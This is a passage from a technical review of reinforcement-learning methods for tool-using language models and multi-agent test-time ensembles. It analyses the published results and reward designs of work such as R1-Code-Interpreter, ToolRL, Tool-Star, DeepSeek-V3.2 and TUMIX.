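The researchers' explanation depends on how often the model already succeeds at a question. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p and earns a reward r of 1 or 0. GRPO compares each reward with m, the average reward of the G attempts in the group. A single reward has variance p(1 − p). The average has variance p(1 − p)/G, and its covariance with any one reward is also p(1 − p)/G. The expected squared difference between a reward and the average is therefore

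E[(r − m)²] = p(1 − p) + p(1 − p)/G − 2p(1 − p)/G = p(1 − p)(1 − 1/G)

GRPO computes the update by multiplying each difference by the direction that would make that attempt more likely, then averaging the results. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected squared size of the update is at most p(1 − p)(1 − 1/G) times the average squared size of those directions. With five attempts, this factor is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for a question the model solves half the time and 0.0475 × 0.8 = 0.038 for one it solves 5% of the time.

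Questions that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails therefore contribute little. The training objective also penalizes the model for moving away from its starting version. The researchers argue that when a batch is full of such questions, this penalty dominates and pulls the model back to where it began.

Because the bound applies to the squared size of the update, the largest possible update shrinks by a factor of about 2.3, not 5. The derivation also leaves out the usual division by the standard deviation, which would give rare successes more weight. With that division, the most important factor is how often a group contains both successes and failures. For five attempts, this happens 94% of the time at p = 0.5 and 23% at p = 0.05, so the conclusion holds with or without the division.

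But the bound doesn't depend on the number of tasks. It would be just as small for a single task that the model solved 5% of the time. It can explain the fall from 27.4 to 3.3 points only if the larger mixture contained more questions that the model almost always or almost never solved. Tasks may also interfere with one another, as when a change that helps with one kind of puzzle hurts another. This experiment can't separate the two causes.

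### Starting with the most useful questions

The researchers responded by ordering the training questions. After the supervised stage, they had the model answer each question 20 times, five times under each of four set-ups. One used only text, one answered with code, one let the model choose, and one used CodeSteer's method with a second copy of the model as the guide. If a share p of the 20 answers was correct, the question's improvement potential was

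Π = 4p(1 − p)

This score is 1 when half the answers are correct and 0 when all or none are. Using four set-ups also gives a high score to questions that the model solves in code but not in text, which are well suited to teaching it when to use code.

They sorted the questions into four groups of equal size. Questions in the top group had a potential of at least 0.64, meaning that between 4 and 16 of the model's 20 answers were correct. The bottom group contained questions that the model had solved at most once or failed at most once. They started GRPO training with the top group and added the next group every 150 steps.

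The table gives accuracy on the 37 held-out tasks, in percentages. Both versions of GRPO started from the supervised model.

| Qwen2.5 model | Untrained, with code | Supervised stage | Plain GRPO | Staged GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 20.1 | 48.0 | 51.5 | 58.0 |
| 7 billion | 38.1 | 57.0 | 60.6 | 66.6 |
| 14 billion | 44.4 | 60.1 | 63.6 | 72.4 |

The researchers report that staging raised GRPO's average gain from 3.4 to 9.3 points, with the training tasks included. On the held-out tasks alone, the gain rose from 3.5 to 10.6 points, so the benefit wasn't limited to puzzles the model had practised. Ordering the questions by difficulty instead of potential gave a gain of 5.8 points. Adding the bottom group in the last stage helped very little, as the theory predicts.

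Even so, the supervised imitation stage added an average of 20.8 points on the held-out tasks, about twice as much as reinforcement learning with staged GRPO. When the researchers skipped the supervised stage, GRPO barely improved the 14-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning worked without a supervised stage in *TORL*, but it started from a model that Qwen's developers had already specialised in mathematics.

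The largest model scored 72.4%, slightly above the 70.9% that GPT-4o scored with OpenAI's Code Interpreter. GPT-4o was also the source of the supervised examples. It dates from May 2024, so scoring above it is weak evidence of how the method compares with current systems. Qwen3-14B, a newer model of the same size as the largest one, scored 62.4% using only text and without this training.

The held-out tasks come from the same collections as the training tasks, but other tests suggest that the skill transfers further. A version trained without any BIG-Bench Hard tasks did about as well on that collection as the original. On GPQA Diamond, the trained 14-billion-parameter model scored 50.2%, compared with 41.2% for the untrained model using CodeSteer's method. On the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the trained model scored 42.0% and the untrained model 33.3%.

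After GRPO, the model also checked its answers with code much more often. In one Blocksworld problem, its program searched too slowly and hit the 60-second limit. The model switched to A*, a faster search algorithm, found a solution, and wrote another program to confirm that the moves were legal. The researchers call the checking emergent, but they had deliberately filled the supervised examples with solutions in several rounds, including ones that changed strategy partway, so the model had seen related behaviour.

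Running the code on separate machines reduced the GPU hours needed to train the largest model from about 4,500 to about 1,845. The researchers describe this as a saving of 39%, but by their own figures it is 59%. A second round of training, with the questions sorted again, did not improve the model further. In the first stage of that round, test scores fell while training rewards rose, a sign that the model was overfitting to a small set of questions.

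### Rewarding the call itself

A reward for the final answer gives no credit to a model that picks the right tool but gets one detail wrong. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) graded the tool call itself in *ToolRL*. They trained small models on 4,000 examples that each included the correct tool calls, mostly calls to functions such as one for booking a ticket.

Their reward adds up three kinds of match with the correct call: the tool's name, the names of its parameters, and the parameters' values. With one correct call, the maximum score is 1 for the tool, 1 for the parameter names, and 1 for each value. The total reward is

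R = 6 · (score / maximum) − 3 + F

where F is 1 if the output has the right format and 0 otherwise. Suppose the correct call books a table at a restaurant called Roma for four people. If the model chooses the right function and restaurant but books for two, it scores 3 out of 4 and gets a reward of 6 × 0.75 − 3 + 1 = 2.5. A perfect call gets 4, and a well-formatted call to an unrelated function gets −2. Five flawed attempts can therefore still receive different rewards, so GRPO has something to learn from even when none of them is fully correct.

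The table shows percentage accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a broad test of tool calls. "Imitation" means supervised training on the same 4,000 examples. The last column shows results for GRPO after supervised training on 400 of them.

| Model | Original | Imitation | GRPO | Imitation, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 19.4 | 40.7 | 46.2 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 33.0 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 46.4 |
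| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.0 | 36.5 | 58.4 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.1 | 44.2 | 44.1 | 42.5 |

GRPO worked best for all three Qwen models, and better without a supervised stage, whereas *R1-Code-Interpreter* found that a supervised stage helped. The reward is a likely reason for the difference. Partial credit gives a model useful feedback before it can complete the task. Without it, a model that fails every puzzle needs examples to get started.

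The training also carried over to a search task. On Bamboogle, the small set of two-step questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's score with a web search tool rose from 69.6% to 72.0%, while training by imitation lowered it to 30.4%. Some models also learned not to use tools in some cases. The 3-billion-parameter model, given only a tool for finding the critical points of functions, ignored it and correctly gave −1/3 as the slope of a line perpendicular to y = 3x + 2.

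Qian and colleagues also tried rewarding longer reasoning. This lowered the smallest model's leaderboard score from 46.2% to 33.2%, and its accuracy at recognising irrelevant tools from 56.4% to 4.5%. The Llama model improved by less than a point.

*R1-Code-Interpreter* raises the main objection to *ToolRL*, which is that the code is simple and the test tasks need little reasoning. The reward makes this hard to avoid because it checks for an exact match with an answer key. That suits a restaurant booking, which has one correct set of values, but many different programs can correctly perform the same calculation. For example, `sum(range(101))` and `100*101//2` both return 5050, and the check would give no credit to whichever one was missing from the key.

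The training also splits long tasks into single steps and supplies the correct history for each one, so the model never has to recover from its own mistakes. This may be why the 7-billion-parameter model solved only 18.1% of the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks after training. The other three models solved less than 4%.

Later work used reinforcement learning with much larger sets of tools. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), a model searches a large repository for the tools it needs, five descriptions at a time. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's F1 score, which penalises both missing and unnecessary tools, from 9.8% to 51.3%. This training teaches a model to choose tools, but not to write a good program or judge a web page.

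### Search and code in the same training run

Training with one tool can damage a model's other abilities. Jin and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model only to search. When Wu, Li and colleagues tested it on GSM8K's word problems, it got 26.9% right, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 62.5% without any tools.

Wu, Li and colleagues used their own method, Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization, to train models on factual questions, mathematics and 8,000 questions meant to need both tools. One of these is how many days passed between the launches of NASA's Artemis I and SpaceX's first Starship. The model has to look up the two dates and subtract them, which gives 155. The training algorithm is a version of DAPO that masks tool outputs and allows four tool calls per attempt.

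They removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table gives the percentage of questions the 3-billion-parameter model answered correctly.

| Version | Facts | Mathematics | Both tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 46.9 | 60.5 | 46.4 |
| No search engine | 14.4 | 62.7 | 13.8 |
| No interpreter | 46.1 | 42.8 | 36.0 |
| No written reasoning | 45.7 | 52.3 | 39.9 |

Search mattered a great deal for factual questions and code execution for mathematics, but each hardly mattered for the other kind of question. The model did slightly better at mathematics without the search engine, perhaps because search was a distraction. The 7-billion-parameter version learned to divide the tools the same way, using only search on Natural Questions and only code on GSM8K.

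The last column is the most relevant to combining tools, but it is only limited evidence that combining them helps. Without the interpreter, the model kept more than three quarters of its accuracy on questions that were supposed to need both tools. Many of these questions seem to need only a simple lookup, such as the closing value of the Dow Jones on a given day, or arithmetic that a model can do in text. If the researchers removed the tools only at test time, a model trained without an interpreter might have lost even less accuracy.

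Joint training still helped on these questions, raising the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 41.4%, when it had both tools but no extra training, to 68.7%. The gain was larger on GSM8K (58.3% to 92.2%) and much smaller on Natural Questions (48.0% to 52.1%). The training and test questions came from the same collections, so some of this improvement may reflect familiarity with their style.

Some answers in the key are wrong, even though three commercial models agreed on each one and people then checked it. According to one, the average person in Japan travels 45.33 kilometres by train per year. Many suburban commuters cover that distance in a day or two, so a model that found the true figure would be penalised.

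The reward for factual answers has a different problem. It can score a wrong answer higher than an acceptable one. Wu, Li and colleagues wanted to accept "Wilhelm Röntgen" for "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", so they gave partial credit according to how many characters differ. The shorter name earns 1 − 7/22, or 0.68. But if the correct answer is 1988, a model that answers 1987 gets only one of the four characters wrong and earns 0.75.

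Training also made the model's attempts much more alike. Entropy, a measure of how much its next-token choices vary, fell from about 1.6 to 0.2, compared with about 0.6 in standard DAPO training. Similar attempts tend to succeed or fail together, so the algorithm has fewer differences in outcome to compare.

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach a few months earlier in *Tool-Star*. They sorted questions by which method solved them. For supervised training, they used the model's text solution if it could answer in text alone, and its solution with tools if it needed them. They saved the questions that neither method solved for reinforcement learning.

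The following average percentages come from Dong and colleagues' results for versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on five mathematics tests and five fact-finding tests. The model trained only with code received retrieved documents for the factual questions.

| Training | Mathematics | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| None, no tools | 45.3 | 7.0 |
| None, both tools | 33.8 | 13.1 |
| Code only (*TORL*) | 53.5 | 22.1 |
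| Search only (Search-R1) | 23.3 | 28.1 |
| Both tools (Tool-Star) | 55.3 | 36.9 |

Giving the untrained model both tools lowered its mathematics score by more than 11 points, much as offering tools disrupted some reasoning models in earlier experiments. Training with both tools fixed this and avoided the specialisation of the single-tool models, but the resulting model scored only 1.8 points higher in mathematics than the one trained with code alone. None of the ten tests focused on questions that need both search and calculation, and Dong and colleagues didn't test their system with either tool removed, so the results mainly show that one small model can learn two separate skills.

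Their reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 1.1 if the model also used both search and code. This has the same flaw as Lin and Xu's first bonus for early code. When every attempt at a question is correct but only some used both tools, training discourages the others for leaving out an unnecessary tool. Removing the extra reward for using both tools lowered the Bamboogle score by only 2.2 points, whereas removing the supervised stage lowered it by 11.7.

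More recent projects use longer tasks. The agent in *WebSeer* (2025) has a search engine, a page reader and a Python interpreter. It submits its answer through another tool call, so it has to decide explicitly when to stop. *QUEST* (2026) trains research agents on synthetic tasks that include writing full reports. It scores their work with rubrics, which are criteria arranged in a tree, so training no longer depends on a short answer. However, a model applying a rubric can accept bad work by mistake, and training then rewards that work.

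*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) tests mixed training for agents that operate computers. After joint reinforcement learning on about 1,500 desktop tasks and 500 web tasks, models of three sizes succeeded more often on both. This suggests that a model can learn from both kinds of task together, at least after thorough supervised training. The baseline was the same models before reinforcement learning, so the results don't show whether separate training would have worked better.

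### What developers disclose

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases its models' weights, has described its training in unusual detail. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), it used more than 10% as much computation for post-training as for pre-training, and trained the model as an agent on about 85,000 tasks.

| Kind of task | Number | Tools | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | Real | Synthetic |
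| Software engineering | 24,667 | Real | From existing sources |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | Real | From existing sources |
| Other tools | 4,417 | Synthetic | Synthetic |

The interpreter tasks cover mathematics, logic and data science, and make up only 7% of the total. For the search tasks, one agent explores an obscure subject on the web and writes a question and its answer. Several other agents then try to answer the question. DeepSeek keeps it only if a checking agent confirms that the original answer is correct and every attempted answer is wrong.

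The "other tools" tasks are meant to be hard to solve but easy to check. One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. The spending limits for the second day depend on the price of that night's hotel. For example, if the hotel costs 800 yuan or more, the day's two meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total. A model generates the data, the tools, the task and a program that checks solutions, then makes the task progressively harder.

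DeepSeek kept only the tasks of this kind that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. The model would still rarely learn from some of these, because if it solves a task 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains a success only about 8% of the time. DeepSeek's version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the bound from *R1-Code-Interpreter* applies to it directly.

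In one of DeepSeek's experiments, reinforcement learning on the synthetic tasks alone produced large gains on three benchmarks that use tools other than search and code. An earlier model, whose tool-use training was limited to search and code environments, showed no improvement on these benchmarks. The two models differed in other ways, but the result suggests that skill with search and code doesn't automatically carry over to unfamiliar tools.

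DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models, including ones for mathematics, agentic coding and search, and used their solutions as supervised examples for a single model. That model scored slightly below the specialists until a final stage of reinforcement learning on all the domains together closed the gap. The developers say that combining the domains in one stage kept the model from forgetting earlier skills, which can happen when a model is trained in successive stages.

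DeepSeek got its first examples of reasoning with tools by prompting a model to produce them. Its prompt for programming problems tells the model to call Python early, up to 20 times, and to "let the code do the heavy lifting". The model followed these instructions only some of the time, but often enough to give reinforcement learning a starting point. The finished model still tended to check its work repeatedly, which often made it run out of context on long tasks.

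*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also starts with separate experts for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, but merges them by on-policy distillation. The combined model writes its own attempts, and training moves its probability q for each possible next token towards the expert's probability p by reducing

Σ q · log(q / p)

which is zero when the two agree. The model gets feedback on every token it writes, so it can learn from a question even if all its attempts fail. This avoids the weak signal that held back plain GRPO on 107 tasks, provided that an expert already exists for each area.

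Much less is public about the leading closed models, as Chen and colleagues noted in 2025. Without knowing the number of tasks of each kind, the rewards, or the results of tests that leave out one kind of training, outsiders can't tell how much of these models' skill comes from practice with tools and how much from stronger general reasoning.

### How far the complaint of 2025 still holds

TORL and ReTool trained only on mathematics, but the complaint that public methods stopped there was already too broad in 2025. ToolRL, Tool-Star and R1-Code-Interpreter, which all came out that year, went beyond mathematics, and by the end of the year DeepSeek had described training on tens of thousands of search and software tasks. In 2026, mathematics is one of several kinds of task used in training.

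Most of the training tasks still have an answer that a program can check, including the competition problems, puzzles and trip planning. Researchers have begun to use rubrics to train models on reports and other open-ended work, but this grading is less reliable. Most experiments that isolate the effect of one choice, such as removing a tool or reordering the questions, used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

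Training that requires search and code together is rarer still. DeepSeek's list has separate entries for search and for the interpreter, but none for questions that need both. Wu, Li and colleagues built a set of such questions, but their model did not need to run code for most of those it answered correctly. In harder questions, the calculation would have to depend on what the search finds, as it does in the comparison of labour markets across states in *OpenSaC*. *OpenSaC* supports such work with a programming library and no additional training.

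## Running several tool-using agents and combining their answers

A developer can also get better results from text, code and search without training a model, by using test-time compute to run several agents. If one agent gets a long sum wrong in text, another that writes a program may get it right.

### Mixing models or repeating the best one

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) describes an early version of this approach that combines different models but uses no tools. Several models answer the question, and another model reads their answers and writes a new one. This process can repeat in layers. With six open models and three layers, the method won 65.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a judge model to compare answers to everyday requests. WizardLM, the best of the six models, won 51.3% alone.

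Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, questioned whether mixing different models helped. They replaced the six models with six answers from one model, WizardLM, a method they call Self-MoA. With two layers, Self-MoA won 65.7% of comparisons and the mixture 59.1%. The original mixture had done about as well as Self-MoA, but with three layers.

They then tested more than 70 mixtures of three small models on three benchmarks and fitted the equation

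t = α·q + β·d + γ

where t is the final score, q is the average accuracy of the models that answer first, and d measures how much their answers differ. Both q and d are in standard deviations, so α and β are comparable. On MATH, α was 4.7 and β was 2.8. On CRUX, a test of predicting what code does, they were 4.5 and 1.4. Diversity helped, but quality mattered more, and adding a weaker model for variety usually lowered quality too much. Mixing won only narrowly, by 0.17 and 0.35 points, on a combined test where each of the three models was best at a different part.

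### How TUMIX works

*TUMIX* (Chen et al., ICLR 2026) used a single model and varied its instructions and tools.

| Agents | Number | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | None |
| Chain of thought | 1 | None |
| Chain of thought ending in a program | 1 | The harness runs the program |
| Search | 1 | The model's own search function |
| Code | 2 | Interpreter, with or without extra hints |
| Code and search | 3 | Both |
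| Guided code and search | 6 | Both, plus a guide like CodeSteer's, with or without extra hints |

The last two kinds come in three versions, which use Google's search interface, the model's own search function, or both. The agents work in rounds:

1. Each of the 15 agents answers the question separately.
2. The harness adds all 15 answers to the question and gives the combined text to every agent, which then answers again.
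3. From the second round on, the model judges whether the answers agree well enough to stop. If they don't, the agents go through another round with the latest answers.
4. After the last round, the most common answer wins.

Ideally, the system would stop when another round was no longer worth its cost. If A_r is the accuracy after round r, the expected gain from another round is

Δ_r = E[A_(r+1) − A_r]

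and the system should stop once Δ_r is no more than λ times the cost of that round, where λ is again the weight given to cost. Nobody knows Δ_r for a particular question, so TUMIX relies on the model's judgement. The prompt for this step is cautious. It tells the model to continue if the answers differ in reasoning or even in phrasing, and it discourages stopping before round three.

### Results at similar cost

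Chen and colleagues compared TUMIX with several other methods, all with access to code and search. One method takes a majority vote among repeated answers from a single agent. Their version of Self-MoA runs the best of the 15 agents repeatedly. Symbolic-MoE sends each question to the agents that did best on that kind of question. DEI has a committee choose among answers from the five best agents.

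The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA is GPQA Diamond, and AIME combines the 2024 and 2025 exams. TUMIX+ runs each agent four times in the first two rounds, so it uses more compute. Apart from TUMIX+ and the single direct answer, the methods use about the same amount of compute.

| Method | HLE, Pro | GPQA, Pro | AIME, Pro | HLE, Flash | GPQA, Flash | AIME, Flash |
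|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 21.6 | 84.6 | 87.3 | 9.7 | 50.0 | 70.0 |
| Majority vote | 28.4 | 84.9 | 94.3 | 17.9 | 63.1 | 80.0 |
| Self-MoA | 29.3 | 85.5 | 94.7 | 18.2 | 65.4 | 80.3 |
| SciMaster | 26.9 | 86.9 | 94.1 | 18.0 | 67.9 | 79.1 |
| Symbolic-MoE | 29.5 | 86.7 | 94.7 | 18.5 | 64.1 | 80.7 |
| DEI | 29.1 | 86.0 | 95.0 | 19.3 | 64.9 | 82.3 |
| TUMIX | 32.3 | 87.9 | 96.7 | 21.2 | 77.3 | 83.3 |
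| TUMIX+ | 34.1 | 88.3 | 96.7 | 23.1 | 82.1 | 86.7 |

The abstract gives an average improvement of "up to 3.55%" over the best competing method, but 3.55 is the mean of two gains, not a maximum. Averaged over the three tests, TUMIX beat Symbolic-MoE by 2.0 points with Pro and DEI by 5.1 points with Flash. Elsewhere, Chen and colleagues give the Flash gain as 5.9 points, which matches the lead over Self-MoA, not DEI.

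With Flash, most of TUMIX's gain comes from GPQA Diamond, where it led DEI by 12.4 points. It led by only 1.9 points on HLE and 1.0 on AIME. With Pro, the better model, it led the next best method by two questions on GPQA Diamond and one problem on AIME. Its 2.8-point lead on HLE, about 70 questions, is the strongest evidence for TUMIX with Pro.

Chen and colleagues chose the agents for Self-MoA, Symbolic-MoE and DEI using Pro's results on HLE, which is also one of the tests in the comparison. This should have helped those three methods on HLE, so it doesn't explain TUMIX's lead. But they also used HLE to study how TUMIX should work, which may have favoured the settings they chose for it.

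TUMIX's gains over a single direct answer are larger, 7.8 points with Pro and 17.4 with Flash, but they reflect both the tools and the many attempts. A majority vote with both tools already gains 4.7 points with Pro and 10.5 with Flash.

SciMaster scored much lower on HLE in Chen and colleagues' test than in its developers' own, where it reached 32.1% on the text-only questions with the open model DeepSeek-R1 (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *SciMaster*). Chen and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the search and code tools, whose source code they didn't have.

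In SciMaster, five copies of an agent solve the question with tools, and five critics each correct one solution. Five rewriters then read all the corrected solutions and each write a new one, and a selector picks the best. Chai and colleagues measured accuracy after each stage:

| Stage | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 without tools | 17.7 |
| Solvers with tools | 21.1 |
| After critics | 25.0 |
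| After rewriters | 30.6 |
| After selector | 32.1 |

Tools added 3.4 points, and the later stages added 11. With only one solution to correct and rewrite, accuracy was 25.5%, so the rewriters seem to benefit from comparing several solutions. Chai and colleagues also report a score of 25.0% without rewriting or selection, but this is the average accuracy of five corrected solutions. A simple vote among them would probably have done better, so the comparison exaggerates what the last two stages add.

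### What diversity, tools and stopping contribute

Chen and colleagues changed one part of TUMIX at a time. The table gives percentage scores.

| Version | HLE, Pro | GPQA, Pro | HLE, Flash | GPQA, Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUMIX, 15 kinds of agent | 32.3 | 87.9 | 21.2 | 77.3 |
| Three kinds, five copies of each | 30.2 | 86.6 | 18.6 | 67.1 |
| One kind, 15 copies | 29.0 | 86.1 | 18.2 | 65.8 |
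| Always five rounds | 32.4 | 86.7 | 20.8 | 77.1 |
| Stop when the majority answer stays the same | 32.4 | 87.7 | 21.3 | 77.4 |
| Agents partly designed by Gemini | 32.7 | 88.1 | 21.9 | 79.8 |

Using 15 kinds of agent instead of one raised the HLE score by about three points with either model. This is good evidence that diversity helps, because every version produced 15 answers per round. In a separate test with groups of 30 available agents, accuracy rose quickly up to about 12 kinds and then levelled off.

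One experiment compared three groups of agents, each made up of five copies of three kinds of agent. One group had no search, one had no code interpreter, and one had both. The groups were about equally accurate in the first round, but the group with both tools reached clearly higher coverage and average accuracy. Code and search therefore seem to help partly by making the agents' answers more varied.

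For the last row of the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new agents, including one that searches before it codes and one that stages a debate. Chen and colleagues kept the 15 that did best on HLE, added them to the original 15, and picked groups with high accuracy and coverage. They report an average improvement of 1.2 points, but the gain was 0.2 with Pro and 2.2 with Flash. The HLE scores are biased upwards because they used the same questions to help select the agents.

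Letting the model judge when to stop cut the number of model calls, including those for judging, to 49% of what the other stopping methods needed. Tokens fell to about 46%, because the later rounds it skipped have longer prompts. Accuracy hardly changed, so the main benefit is less computation. The minimum of two rounds is still necessary, because when the model could stop after one, it was often too confident and accuracy fell.

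### Coverage is lower than it looks, and selection is hard

If agents made mistakes independently, even weak ones would soon cover nearly every question. For 15 agents with accuracies p₁ to p₁₅,

coverage = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₅)

If 15 independent agents each had an accuracy of 20%, at least one would answer correctly on 1 − 0.8^15, or 96%, of the questions. TUMIX's 15 agents averaged 21.1% on HLE in the first round, but at least one was correct on only 51.9% of the questions, about the same as for three independent agents of that accuracy. All 15 use the same model, so they lack many of the same facts and tend to get the same questions wrong.

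Chen and colleagues also mention coverage of at least 65% and accuracy of about 34%. These figures probably describe TUMIX+, which scored 34.1% and generates four times as many answers in its first two rounds. Either way, the agents often produced a correct answer that the system did not select. Suppose four of 15 agents are right, seven share the same wrong answer and the other four each give a different wrong answer. The question counts as covered, but a majority vote picks the wrong answer.

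Sharing answers makes the average agent more accurate, but it also eliminates correct answers. These are Pro's percentages on HLE:

| Round | Coverage | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.9 | 21.1 |
| 2 | 44.2 | 28.7 |
| 3 | 43.5 | 30.4 |
| 4 | 37.0 | 31.7 |
| 5 | 34.9 | 32.2 |
| 6 | 33.9 | 32.4 |

By round six, every agent scored between 32.0% and 32.5%. The number of questions that at least one agent answered correctly had fallen by about 450 out of 2,500, and was only slightly higher than the number the average agent answered correctly. On GPQA Diamond, even average accuracy fell after the second round.

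Chen and colleagues argue that sharing broadens the search at first. They write that fewer questions have all 15 answers wrong in round two than in round one, but their table contradicts this, because coverage (the share of questions with at least one correct answer) fell from 51.9% to 44.2%.

The selection method matters most in early rounds, when the agents still disagree and a vote does much better than picking an agent at random. By the later rounds, the agents have mostly settled on one answer, so any method gives nearly the same result. An early vote can therefore achieve much of what further rounds would, which may be why stopping early reduces accuracy so little.

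### Why TUMIX and Self-MoA disagree

TUMIX beat repeated use of its best agent, whereas Self-MoA, which samples one model repeatedly, beat a mixture of models. Both results make sense given how much each mixture lowered average quality. In Li, Lin and colleagues' experiment, WizardLM alone won 53.1% of comparisons, almost 16 points more than the six models' average of 37.3%. TUMIX's best agent scored 23.0% on HLE in the first round, only 1.8 points above the average of all 15 agents. In these experiments, changing the tools produced different answers with a much smaller loss of quality than changing the model.

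Li, Lin and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they combined 30 answers from Qwen2-7B and then added a second model. Adding a model of about the same ability raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by around two points, while adding a weaker model lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

Mixing models can also work if the system doesn't have to use all of them on every question. In *Team of Thoughts* (2026), one model acts as an orchestrator and calls others according to their skills. These mixed teams beat teams built from a single model on reasoning and programming tasks. But with up to 100 models to call, the orchestrator became a bottleneck.

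### Whether stronger models still benefit

*PoTRE* (Kankariya and Arık, 2026) tested a different mixture of four agents on newer Gemini models. One agent answers directly, one plans before it answers, one has a proposer and a verifier argue for up to five turns, and one generates eight candidates and picks one. The model then chooses among the four results. The table gives percentage accuracy on HLE without search.

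| Model | One answer | Vote of 8 | Vote of 16 | PoTRE | PoTRE's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.4 | 39.1 | 37.3 | 39.8 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.9 | 39.0 | 40.2 | 44.0 | 50.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.2 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 49.9 | 56.0 |

The strongest model still gained almost eight points over a single answer, and four points over a vote among 16 answers. But varied strategies don't always do better. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, a vote among 16 answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 80.0% and PoTRE solved 78.3%, a difference of two puzzles.

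Search greatly reduced the ensemble's advantage over the direct agent. With Google Search, Gemini 3.1 Pro's direct agent scored 55.4% on HLE, higher than the full ensemble without search. The best single agent, which generates eight candidates, scored 57.2%, and the full PoTRE ensemble scored 58.4%. PoTRE thus beat the direct agent by 3.0 points with search, compared with 9.2 without it. A developer with a limited budget should probably give one agent good tools before paying for several agents.

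Coverage with search was 64.6%, so PoTRE missed 155 questions that at least one agent had answered correctly. In the tests without search, Kankariya and Arık examined questions where wrong answers outvoted a correct one. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, this happened on 140 questions, and the final step still chose correctly on 58 of them. They describe this as a net gain of 2.3 percentage points, but 58 is 2.3% of the 2,500 questions, so the figure doesn't subtract questions where the final step rejected a correct majority.

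When all four agents gave different answers, PoTRE's final step did about as well as choosing at random. With Gemini 3 Flash, one of the four answers was correct on 20.7% of those questions, and PoTRE chose it on 5.8%. Even on the 1,217 questions where all four agents agreed, the final answer was right only 52.4% of the time.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that adding agents helps less once a single agent performs above a certain level on a task, and that it adds overhead on tasks with many tool calls. Teams ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent on financial questions that divide into separate parts to 70.0% worse on planning tasks where each step depends on the last.

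### Longer tasks and agent teams

Voting works best when answers are short. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) argues that long trajectories vary too much to compare by counting answers or measuring confidence, and instead uses an agent to reason over them. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) finds that more parallel attempts raise pass@k, but agents often can't tell which attempt is correct, which limits the practical gain.

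Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, tried voting on each step of a task. The open model GPT-OSS-120B proposed several actions on a website, such as clicking a button, and the agent took the most common one. On 300 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, success fell from 22.6% with one proposal per step to 15.1% with 20, while tokens per task rose from 169,000 to 3.6 million. Success probably fell because proposals with the same meaning but different wording split the vote.

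Having the model review five proposals and choose one raised success to 27.4%, compared with 20.2% for a vote among five. But it sometimes overruled a correct action that nearly all the proposals had in common. Lee and colleagues therefore call on this reviewer only when the vote is close. One of their measures is the margin

Δ = p₁ − p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two most popular actions. If ten proposals split nine to one, the margin is 0.8 and the agent can act at once. If they split five, four and one, it is 0.1 and a review is worth paying for. This improved on plain voting by up to 11.8% and used fewer tokens than sampling and reviewing at every step.

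Selection is much easier when a program can score every attempt, as it can for the speed of GPU code or the progress of a formal proof. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 12 such tasks. Agents using the open model Qwen3.8-27B each worked for 12 hours, alone or in teams that shared a forum. With 100 agents in total, the best of ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and scored 27% higher on average. The best team of ten also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them.

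They explain the result with a simple model. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is

μ + σ·a_N

where a_N is 0 for one attempt, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for 100. On a machine-learning task about classifying the nodes of a graph, single agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, which gives 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1 for the best of ten. The higher average more than makes up for having fewer attempts. One large team gets no benefit from variation, because it is only one attempt.

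Forum members often copied each other, and agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed. Copying spreads good ideas quickly, but in a large team it leads everyone to the same solution, much as TUMIX's agents converge when they read each other's answers. Dividing TUMIX's agents into separate groups might preserve more correct answers, but the system would still have to choose between the groups' answers without a program to score them.

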